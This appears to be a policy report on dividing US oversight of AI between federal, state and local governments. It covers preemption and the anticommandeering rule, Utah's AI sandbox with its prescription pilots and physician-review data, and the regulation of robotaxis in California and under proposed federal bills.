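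Many uses of AI are more local. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on an economic theory under which each issue belongs to the most local government that can manage it and takes full account of its policy's effects. A Colorado rule on how Denver landlords screen tenants could pass that test. A Colorado rule on how developers train their models would be less likely to pass, because customers in other states would bear part of the cost.

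But the national and local parts of AI are hard to separate. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, which defends state authority, points out that many harms from deployed AI begin with choices made during development. A tool may unfairly reject a Denver tenant because of training data that a developer in another state chose years earlier.

### How much do divided rules cost?

Castro (2025) argues in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* that a general-purpose technology should not have 50 state rulebooks. Complying with different rules costs money, but Fu and Phillips-Robins found that differences alone do not usually justify preemption. The savings from uniformity must also outweigh the benefits of local choice.

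Carmakers came to accept two sets of emissions standards, but not more, which shows how much variation between states an industry can tolerate. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that the state was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. In 1967 Congress agreed to override state emissions rules but let California seek a waiver.

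Snead and Seibler dismissed the same worry about drone rules, but they were too optimistic about long delivery routes. Software companies can sometimes adapt more easily, as xAI planned to do by suspending features in Minnesota. That works only if the company can switch off what the rule covers. If two states required incompatible training methods, a developer would have to build two models or leave one of the states. The premise about costs is therefore strong for rules on training and much weaker for rules on notices, appeals or a single feature.

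### Does expertise require exclusive federal power?

Regulating some technologies takes more specialists than a state can easily hire. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the most advanced AI models need similar federal expertise, especially to assess whether the models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, takes aviation software as a model for documentation and independent validation, but cautions that aviation's technical standards may not apply directly to AI.

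This supports a strong federal role in testing AI models, but the federal government does not have to do all the enforcement. Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt state nutrition labeling laws after many states began considering them in the late 1980s. Congress wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. An AI law could work the same way. The FAA, by contrast, keeps enforcement of drone safety rules to itself.

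### Do local harms require new local law?

State agencies know their housing and insurance markets, so they are well placed to deal with AI in those fields. The dispute is over whether their existing laws are enough. The White House's March 2026 framework would leave states mainly with their general laws.

Just Security objects that AI companies tell legislators that existing general law already covers AI, but deny this in court. In lawsuits over suicides and violence involving chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and therefore outside product liability law. They have also denied owing a duty of care to users who seek therapy from a chatbot.

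Courts may reject those defenses. Still, states had a similar problem with drones, and some found that their voyeurism laws didn't cover everything a flying camera could do. The premise about local harms holds, but states will probably need some AI-specific laws in addition to their general ones.

### Which subjects should governments divide?

The comparison with drones supports dividing AI oversight by subject only if governments can clearly define the subjects. The usual proposal for AI would have the federal government regulate development and the states regulate deployment, which Fu and Phillips-Robins call a natural place to start.

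Just Security doubts that courts could apply that division. For example, a state might require developers to audit training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers, and a judge could place that rule on either side of the division. AI agents make the division even harder to apply, because some can adjust their own parameters while carrying out a customer's task.

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) proposes a more practical test, that Congress should preempt state law only as far as its own new rules extend. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies, it could preempt state laws that do the same, but it would have no reason to preempt state laws on self-driving cars. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since courts have held that federal law displaces state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by concern about radiation, but many other state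 laws on the plants survive. Under a similar approach to AI, judges may have to work out why a legislature passed a law, as with drones.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

When Congress has preempted state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. The Airline Deregulation Act is a partial exception, because it also reduced federal regulation of airlines. But the act was narrow, and Bullock notes that it did not affect state laws on damaged luggage or airport zoning. He calls the 2025 AI moratorium unprecedented because it was so broad and included no federal rule to replace the state laws.

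Congress also rarely takes over a whole policy area, and it can move the boundary between federal and state authority as a technology develops. Cities were the main regulators of electric power until states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock writes that if Congress had barred state electricity laws at the start, the federal government would have had to license electricians.

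Drone law has changed in the same way, most recently when Congress extended counter-drone powers to trained state and local police. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump handed cops the power to jam drones* (2026) praises the change because federal officers cannot guard every prison and stadium from a central control room.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to act is after conflicting state laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. Bullock would limit any preemption of state AI laws to a short period, perhaps two years. He argues that even three years may be too long because ChatGPT had not yet been released three years before he wrote.

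### Which of the 2025 judgments have changed?

Fu and Phillips-Robins applied this history to the state AI laws of September 2025 and concluded that Congress did not yet need to preempt them all. Some of the circumstances they considered have since changed.

| Judgment in September 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three states were considering targeted bills on the most advanced models | California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws |
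| Conflicting rules for developers were possible but had not arrived | Still largely true, although reporting deadlines differ |
| Colorado alone had a broad law with extensive duties for developers | Colorado has replaced it with a narrower law |
| Congress could step in quickly if a state went too far | Congress has not enacted any AI preemption |

The new frontier laws strengthen the case for a federal transparency rule, which Fu and Phillips-Robins had suggested as a starting point. They do less to support broad preemption. New York's bill would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks, but its final law is mainly about disclosure.

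Colorado now looks less likely to set national policy. In March 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* reported that numerous states had enacted or were considering comprehensive AI rules, consumer protections or oversight requirements for health care. These laws vary widely, and many may place few duties on developers. Colorado's own legislature has since retreated.

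Fu and Phillips-Robins's judgment about Congress's speed has held up worst. They relied on Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a weaker national standard. But about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending, and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. There is no comparable agreement about AI's risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported in late November that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. The executive branch has also been slow. Only the Justice Department met the deadline in Trump's December 2025 order, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

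### Can Congress ban state AI laws and put nothing in their place?

A case about sports betting limits how Congress could write such a ban. A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its ban on betting, and several sports leagues sued.

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal statute. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass a law or forbid them to pass one. He compared the statute's prohibition to putting federal officers in state chambers "armed with the authority to stop legislators from voting". Lawyers call this limit on Congress the anticommandeering rule.

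A federal law can preempt state law only if Congress enacts it under one of its constitutional powers and it restricts private parties or gives them rights. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded as an order to states, but the Supreme Court interpreted it as giving airlines a right to operate subject only to certain federal constraints.

A statute that only told states not to regulate AI would therefore be open to challenge. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct in order to preempt state law. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* says it is unclear whether even a narrow, short ban would be lawful.

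Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*, arguing that Congress can create a right without a regulatory scheme, as it did in 1866 when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. He thinks a moratorium could give people a right not to be subject to certain state AI laws. He suggests that Congress say so directly by making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a given date. He still thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea.

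Riggs has the better reading of the opinion, which accepts federal laws that confer rights as well as those that impose duties. But the airlines in Alito's example remained under federal regulation, and a judge could rule differently on a law that left AI developers with almost no federal rules. No court has had to decide this question, because the 2025 moratorium never became law.

The anticommandeering rule also prevents Congress from ordering state officials to enforce a federal AI law. But Congress can offer states a choice, as a federal coal mining law did by letting them run the program themselves or leave it to the federal government. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that Congress may also let states regulate an activity only if they meet federal standards. Dorf (2018), in *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA*, describes a related method called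 "conditional pre-emption", in which Congress bans an activity itself but makes exceptions where state law permits it. Under the federal-standards approach, Congress could let Colorado regulate AI hiring tools only if its rules met a national minimum.

### AI has no FAA

When small drones became common, the FAA already had a safety statute and decades of experience with aircraft, while the federal center that evaluates AI models has neither. This difference favors state authority for now. After a judge struck down Newton's drone rules, the FAA's Part 107 rules still applied to commercial flights there. If Congress preempted California's frontier law without a replacement, no comparable federal statute would apply.

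The strongest reply is that Congress can create the missing agency. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Under his plan, frontier models would have to pass testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal is milder because its evaluator could not block a release. Even so, most of the institutions it requires do not exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

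Amodei's comparison fits airliners better than small drones, which need no federal airworthiness certificate. Testing before release makes sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but making the user responsible, as drone rules do, may be enough for an agent that schedules dentist appointments.

Others reject an AI version of the FAA altogether. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) predicts that mandatory review would harm competition and add little security. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic have responded coldly to Amodei's proposals.

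These critics are right that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as the delays to Part 108 suggest. That is a good reason to limit which models an AI regulator tests, but it is not evidence that states could test them better.

### AI has many uses and many regulators

Aircraft share airspace, so a drone and a helicopter that follow different rules may collide, whereas a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's lending software do not interfere with each other. This difference favors dividing AI oversight by field among the state and federal agencies that already regulate those fields. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, tested this approach on commercial aviation. It concluded that the FAA could generally govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control with its existing powers, and that a similar approach could work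 in many other sectors. A state insurance department, for example, might use its existing powers to regulate software that sets premiums.

A hospital and a bank may both use products built on the same AI model, so a flaw in it could affect both. Neither a medical board nor a banking regulator is likely to have the staff to test the model. This is a convincing argument for federal oversight of the model, but not for letting the federal government decide how a hospital must explain a diagnosis to a patient.

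### Software may have no obvious location

A park ranger can see where a drone is, and Remote ID broadcasts its location. An AI agent might run on servers in Virginia, use a model from a California developer and buy goods for a customer in Ohio. Several states might claim authority over the same purchase, or each might leave it to the others, which favors federal authority.

A state can reply that the person harmed has a location, and the company usually has an office or a bank account. Minnesota did not need to know where xAI's computers were to ban a feature used on its residents' pictures. The Constitution limits state laws with out-of-state effects but does not forbid all of them. This argument is much weaker when nobody can find out who deployed the agent.

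### Serious AI harms may cross borders at once

A small drone that crashes may injure people on one street, while an AI agent could attack hospitals in ten states in one afternoon. Amodei warned in June that serious biological risks and risks from autonomous AI might arrive soon. The case for federal authority is strongest for dangers like these, because federal agencies have national security expertise that states lack.

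Just Security replies that an interstate danger gives Congress a reason to regulate but does not show that states should be barred from regulating too. While Congress debates, state laws may provide some of the few binding duties to report serious incidents. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* makes a similar argument about lending before the 2008 financial crisis, when state regulators tried to stop abusive practices. It treats aggressive federal preemption as a threat to effective regulation.

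That history is a good reason to keep state laws until a federal replacement works, but it is less useful in an emergency. A state could order a developer to stop serving its residents, but an agent running in another state could still attack a hospital in the first state.

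## Can sandboxes and waivers work for AI?

A regulatory sandbox relaxes specific rules for a limited time while a regulator watches a new product in use. Utah's AI sandbox, created in 2024, has produced useful evidence about one medical product and led officials to tighten its conditions. It has done less to show what the permanent rules should be. Utah can relax only its own rules, so an AI system that prescribes medicine there may still need federal permission.

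### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox but cannot relax a rule alone. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

A company with a health care product first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. If the office wants to go further, the company writes a second proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's risks and how the company would control them. Outside experts review it, and the office tests the product for ways to make it fail. The parties then negotiate an agreement, which the state publishes.

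The state may set a rule aside, reduce fines, or give the company time to fix a violation before punishing it. Utah's first agreement, signed in December 2024, gave ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenage students, 30 days to correct the problem if the app provided therapy that requires a license, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

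In exchange, the company accepts limits on the product's use and agrees to safeguards and consumer disclosures. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires the office to audit participants regularly and lets it end an agreement at any time, for any reason. The company must also file monthly and quarterly reports. By the end of the eleventh month it submits an annual report, in which it may ask for an extension or a permanent change in the law. When an agreement expires, the ordinary rules apply again.

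### Acne prescriptions from Nolla Health

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment without an office visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system uses clinical information and photographs of the patient's face to choose from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

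Physician oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the system issues it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that these reviews take place daily. In the last stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.

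The state's FAQ describes a different schedule. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, after which reviews become weekly and finally monthly. Moving to the next stage requires at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, and no case in which the system ignored a mandatory stop. The difference matters to patients because a daily review could catch a bad prescription before someone has used the wrong cream for a week. The signed agreement binds Nolla, but most patients are more likely to read the FAQ.

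### Results from the prescription-renewal pilot

Utah already had an AI prescribing system, which a company called Doctronic launched in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers about 190 drugs and is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the pilot's first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

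In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. They appear in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| AI's decision | Share of cases | How often the reviewing physician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% |
| Refer the patient to a physician | 28% | 69% |

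Together, these figures mean that physicians agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. Their disagreements over renewals were more serious than those over referrals. They disagreed with a renewal when they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, and a patient could be harmed if nobody asked for it. In the disputed referrals, they thought the AI had been too cautious, which takes up more of the patient's time.

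A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of the two physicians found it appropriate. That figure is biased in the system's favor, because the second physician could approve a renewal the first had questioned but could not catch a mistake the first had approved.

The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, but the results were still more informative than the company's advertising. At launch, Doctronic claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time, according to Fortune (2026). The two figures may measure different things, but the gap is a good reason to test such a system under supervision before relying on its maker's numbers.

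After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by trying to trick the system. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

During the pilot, the state removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list and tightened the conditions for reducing physician review. Originally Doctronic could advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but now it needs 250 within each group of medications. This change is sensible because success with blood pressure pills is little evidence of success with antidepressants.

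### What critics say about the pilots

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was in use. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a physician may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects and new drug interactions.

The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The office later formed a working group with the board, and Nolla consulted the board before launching.

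Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board. It argued that an office with expertise in technology should not overrule medical experts about medicine. It also warned that busy physicians might approve whatever the AI recommends. The five-month results are somewhat reassuring on that point, because the physicians disagreed with the AI fairly often. But the trial was closely watched, and physicians may become less careful once reviewing the AI's work is routine.

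The American College of Physicians (2026) opposed autonomous renewals that lack independently validated evidence. Utah has since started an outside evaluation of the Doctronic data, and the office also plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators. This answers much of the objection if the evaluators finish before physician review is loosened.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, thought the Doctronic contract left it unclear who would be accountable if the AI's mistakes injured patients. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is clearer. It bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's authorized outputs. The office also requires insurance or self-insurance for these risks and a licensed physician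 responsible for each prescription.

Mello also worried about "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. Every party must sign any change to Nolla's approved plan, which gives the state a veto but does not guarantee another full review.

Supporters argue that delay also harms patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they do not take their medicine as prescribed, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. A quick renewal could clearly help someone who has run out of pills on a Saturday night, but Utah has not yet shown that the pilot saves lives.

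The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the pilot might also make better use of scarce health care workers. That benefit depends on reducing physician review, the part of the plan that worries critics most.

### The Texas sandbox and the SANDBOX Act

Texas created its own sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

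| Program | Rules it can relax | Who decides | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State | The AI office and the head of the relevant agency | One year, plus two one-year extensions |
| Texas | State | The Department of Information Resources and the relevant agencies | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal | The relevant federal agency, subject to appeal to the White House science office | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten |

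Utah and Texas allow tests of similar length, but Utah has to decide each year whether to continue. At that point, the state can stop a disappointing trial without accusing the company of breaking its agreement. Texas cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as its ban on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm.

Under Cruz's bill, a company would apply for a waiver to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency refused, the office's director could overrule it on appeal. This would speed up decisions when an agency is merely slow or timid, but it would also let an official with a broad interest in promoting technology overrule the agency's safety specialists. Utah instead lets the head of the relevant agency stop an agreement by refusing to sign it.

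### Why one government's waiver may not be enough

Nolla must still follow every federal, state and local law that its agreement does not expressly waive or modify. Utah can waive its own rule about who may prescribe, but not the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might have had to review it before the pilot began.

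So far the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That is weaker protection than a waiver, because the agency could change its mind after an injury or under a new president, and Utah officials could not stop it.

Conversely, a federal waiver would leave state law in place. If the SANDBOX Act became law and a company obtained relief from an FDA rule for an AI that prescribes acne cream, the company would still need to satisfy each state's medical practice laws before treating patients there. Similarly, a Part 107 waiver did not excuse drone operators from state privacy and trespass law.

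A company could therefore need one federal waiver and dozens of state agreements to offer the same service nationwide. That would be slow, but it would let a cautious state wait for Utah's results. The FDA and a state could reduce the duplication by reviewing one application together, with the FDA judging the software and the state judging how physicians supervise it.

### Four tests from the drone programs

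An AI sandbox could repeat two mistakes from the drone programs. The FAA collected thousands of waiver applications without a formal way to learn from them, and the Integration Pilot Program logged many safe flights but never tried out local limits.

**Does the program state in advance what data would justify a general rule?** Utah does this only in part. Its agreements set numerical targets, but these determine when one company may operate with less supervision. Legion Health, another company in a renewal pilot, must reach more than 98 percent agreement with physicians on 250 requests and then more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If Legion meets those targets, other companies will still not know what they would have to prove, and the state will not be committed to changing its law.

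The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. If a system makes no serious errors in 250 independent cases, its true error rate could still be up to about 1.2 percent by a standard statistical estimate. At that rate, 100,000 similar renewals could include as many as 1,200 serious errors. Utah could commit to proposing a general rule for one class of drugs after, for example, 10,000 renewals with a serious error rate no higher than physicians'. Instead, the 2026 amendments removed the office's general duty to set benchmarks with participants, although individual agreements still contain them.

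The European Union's AI Act comes somewhat closer. It calls for a plan that sets out a sandbox project's objectives, timeframe and methods, as *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* explains. Such a plan could also specify the evidence needed for a permanent rule.

**Does it publish failures?** Utah does better here than the FAA did. The office expects companies to publish, with their quarterly reports, how often and broadly why physicians disagreed with the AI. It has also disclosed the weaknesses that outside testers found in Doctronic's system. But its published process covers only proposals that lead to an agreement. State officials told the medical board they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. A short explanation of each rejection would help other companies avoid the same mistakes, much as examples of acceptable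 safety procedures would have helped drone operators.

Utah's sandbox has so far mostly tested whether products work, rather than how regulators share authority. The state did learn something about sharing authority from its dispute with the medical board, which arose because it had left the board out. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, suggested that similar conflicts could follow in other states with sandboxes, including Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

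Utah could run a better test because its 2026 amendments let cities and other local governments join agreements. The state could then compare places that supervise the same product differently. Officials are also considering a permanent system modeled on physician licensing. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, while the state would monitor it through a "digital residency" and then enforce professional standards. A pilot of that system would test an actual division of federal and state authority.

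**Does it end?** Utah's pilots are supposed to end. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the company had no right to an extension. But the 2026 amendments raised the maximum length of a pilot from two years to three, and a service will be harder to close once patients depend on it. The SANDBOX Act's ten-year limit would be much weaker, since a company could build a national business in that time under more favorable rules than its competitors have. Drone companies experienced with waivers gained a similar advantage while the FAA delayed Part 108.

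*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of planned European rules, cautions that sandboxes are unsuited to authorizing new technology on a large scale. A state can stay within that limit by deciding, before the last extension runs out, whether to write a rule open to every qualified company or let the old rule return. If Utah does neither with AI prescriptions, it will repeat the FAA's practice of granting exceptions one company at a time.

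## How could oversight of AI agents in physical space be divided?

Federal regulators could judge whether software drives safely, states could license fleets and enforce traffic law, and cities could control where vehicles stop and clear emergency scenes. Robotaxi oversight in the United States only partly follows this pattern. No federal standard yet covers how a car drives itself, so states such as California have written their own rules, which leave cities a small role. Sidewalk delivery robots are mainly a matter for states and cities. The hardest case is an AI model that controls several kinds of machine, because each kind has its own regulator but no agency is responsible for the model's everyday mistakes.

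### A car that is also its driver

The federal government customarily regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. States license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write traffic laws. If a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states may enforce only an identical standard for that aspect.

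This division depends on a human driver. The carmaker is responsible for making brakes that work, and the driver for using them in time. In a robotaxi, the company's software does both jobs. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. But the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that NHTSA called it "an independent question" whether the software brakes when it should. No federal standard tests the software's judgment the way a state road test examines a human driver's.

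The two kinds of rule can overlap, as they have for Waymo, the largest U.S. robotaxi company. Its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A human driver who does this commits a traffic offense, but when a robotaxi does it, every car with the same software may have the same defect. After its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also barred the cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Both responses were useful because a recall covers cars in every state, while a state can keep them off particular roads until the company fixes the problem.

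NHTSA already investigates driving behavior when it suspects a defect. In May 2026 it began examining crashes in Texas involving Avride, another robotaxi developer, including how the company's software changed lanes. The agency now plans to set standards in advance by identifying "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that officials aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. Such standards would fill a gap, but they would also extend federal regulation into an area traditionally left to the states. If NHTSA adopted a standard for yielding to ambulances, for instance, a company could argue that a state may no longer set a different one.

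Companies need federal exemptions for designs that the old standards did not anticipate. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls, asked NHTSA in September 2025 to exempt it from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA approved the request in the summer of 2026. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Cybercab, which Tesla deployed in Austin without going through the exemption process. A federal exemption does not replace a state permit, so a company like Zoox needs both to carry paying passengers in California.

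### California's permits and police notices

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies.

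A large company can meet the mileage requirement without much difficulty. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 50,000 miles in five days and might not encounter a flood or a blackout. The safety case can address such rare events directly, so its quality probably matters more than the mileage.

California also has a substitute for the traffic ticket. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If public safety requires it, the DMV can then limit the size of the fleet, its speed, or where and in what weather it operates. This makes more sense than a fine for one car, because other cars in the fleet will probably make the same mistake.

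Cities have one significant power, which is to electronically mark an area as closed to automated vehicles during an emergency. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out until the incident ends. This lets a fire chief clear robotaxis from a burning block without judging how well they drive. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The FAA gives cities no similar power over drones because it considers local geofencing requirements preempted.

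### What San Francisco can and cannot control

Many California officials want cities to have more than emergency powers. Senate Bill 915 would have let cities issue their own permits to robotaxi companies and decide how, when and where the cars could operate. A state Assembly committee removed the local powers on June 14, 2024, and the bill was shelved soon after (Blalock, 2024, *California Bill Allowing Local Regulation of Driverless Cars Is Amended, Then Shelved*).

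Two failures in San Francisco revived the dispute. During a power outage on December 20, 2025, traffic lights failed and Waymo cars stalled in the road. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic ran out of battery power, and city shuttles were trapped in the gridlock. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for stronger rules, but KQED reported that he had little authority to set them, even in his own city. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reported that Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is nearby, then announced a federal bill on company hotlines and training for first responders.

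Requiring separate permits from every city would be a poor solution, because a robotaxi in the Bay Area can cross several city limits in one trip and few cities could afford experts to evaluate its software. But San Francisco officials know where crowds will gather on July 4, so they, rather than the state, could decide which streets robotaxis should avoid that evening. California could extend its emergency closures to planned events, with a few days' notice. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority has instead asked for more data from companies and permits that depend on performance. A state could do both without creating a separate driving standard for each city.

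Other states face the same question. In February 2026, Portland's city council showed little enthusiasm for a state robotaxi bill, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026). Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017 and recently added statewide safety rules by law. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) linked public interest in the new law to incidents such as a Waymo car driving into floodwater.

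### Would Congress override the states?

Congress has considered two bills that would change the division, but neither has become law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 covers automated vehicles in general. Its February text, Bilirakis' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for each system. States and cities could not then prohibit the manufacturer from selling the system or introducing it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would have to give NHTSA the safety case on request but would not need the agency's approval before selling the system.

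States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, insurance rules and congestion management, and injured people could still sue. States could no longer write their own crash-reporting rules for manufacturers, but would get access to federal crash data instead.

California's permits would cause the most litigation. The bill preserves state authority over how vehicles operate only if that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. A permit that depends on test miles and a safety case is clearly related to performance, so a company could argue that the bill does not protect California's power to require one. California could reply that the bill stops states from blocking sales, while a permit controls the use of a car on public roads. The police notices look safer from legal challenge because they enforce traffic law.

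The bill would give NHTSA until September 30, 2027, to finish a standard for safety cases, but its preemption clause has no similar delay. A state could therefore lose power over a vehicle before federal regulators had decided exactly what the vehicle's safety case must contain. Congress could avoid this by leaving state permits in place until the federal standard takes effect.

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with Ohio Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her support and voted no, but she still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

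A bill that covers trucks did better. In May the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a general transportation bill with a section on automated commercial vehicles. It would require manufacturers to show that these vehicles are at least as safe as ones with human drivers, and would extend existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws to them. Trucks and cars are in separate bills partly because a different committee handles car safety (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

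The full House never voted on the truck bill. In *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, Wilson (2026) reported that Congress extended the existing transportation law until December 11, 2026, to avoid a funding dispute before the midterms. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) expected no vote before the new Congress but wrote that Representative Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, wants to use the bill as a starting point. The SELF DRIVE Act will also have to be reintroduced if it does not pass by early January.

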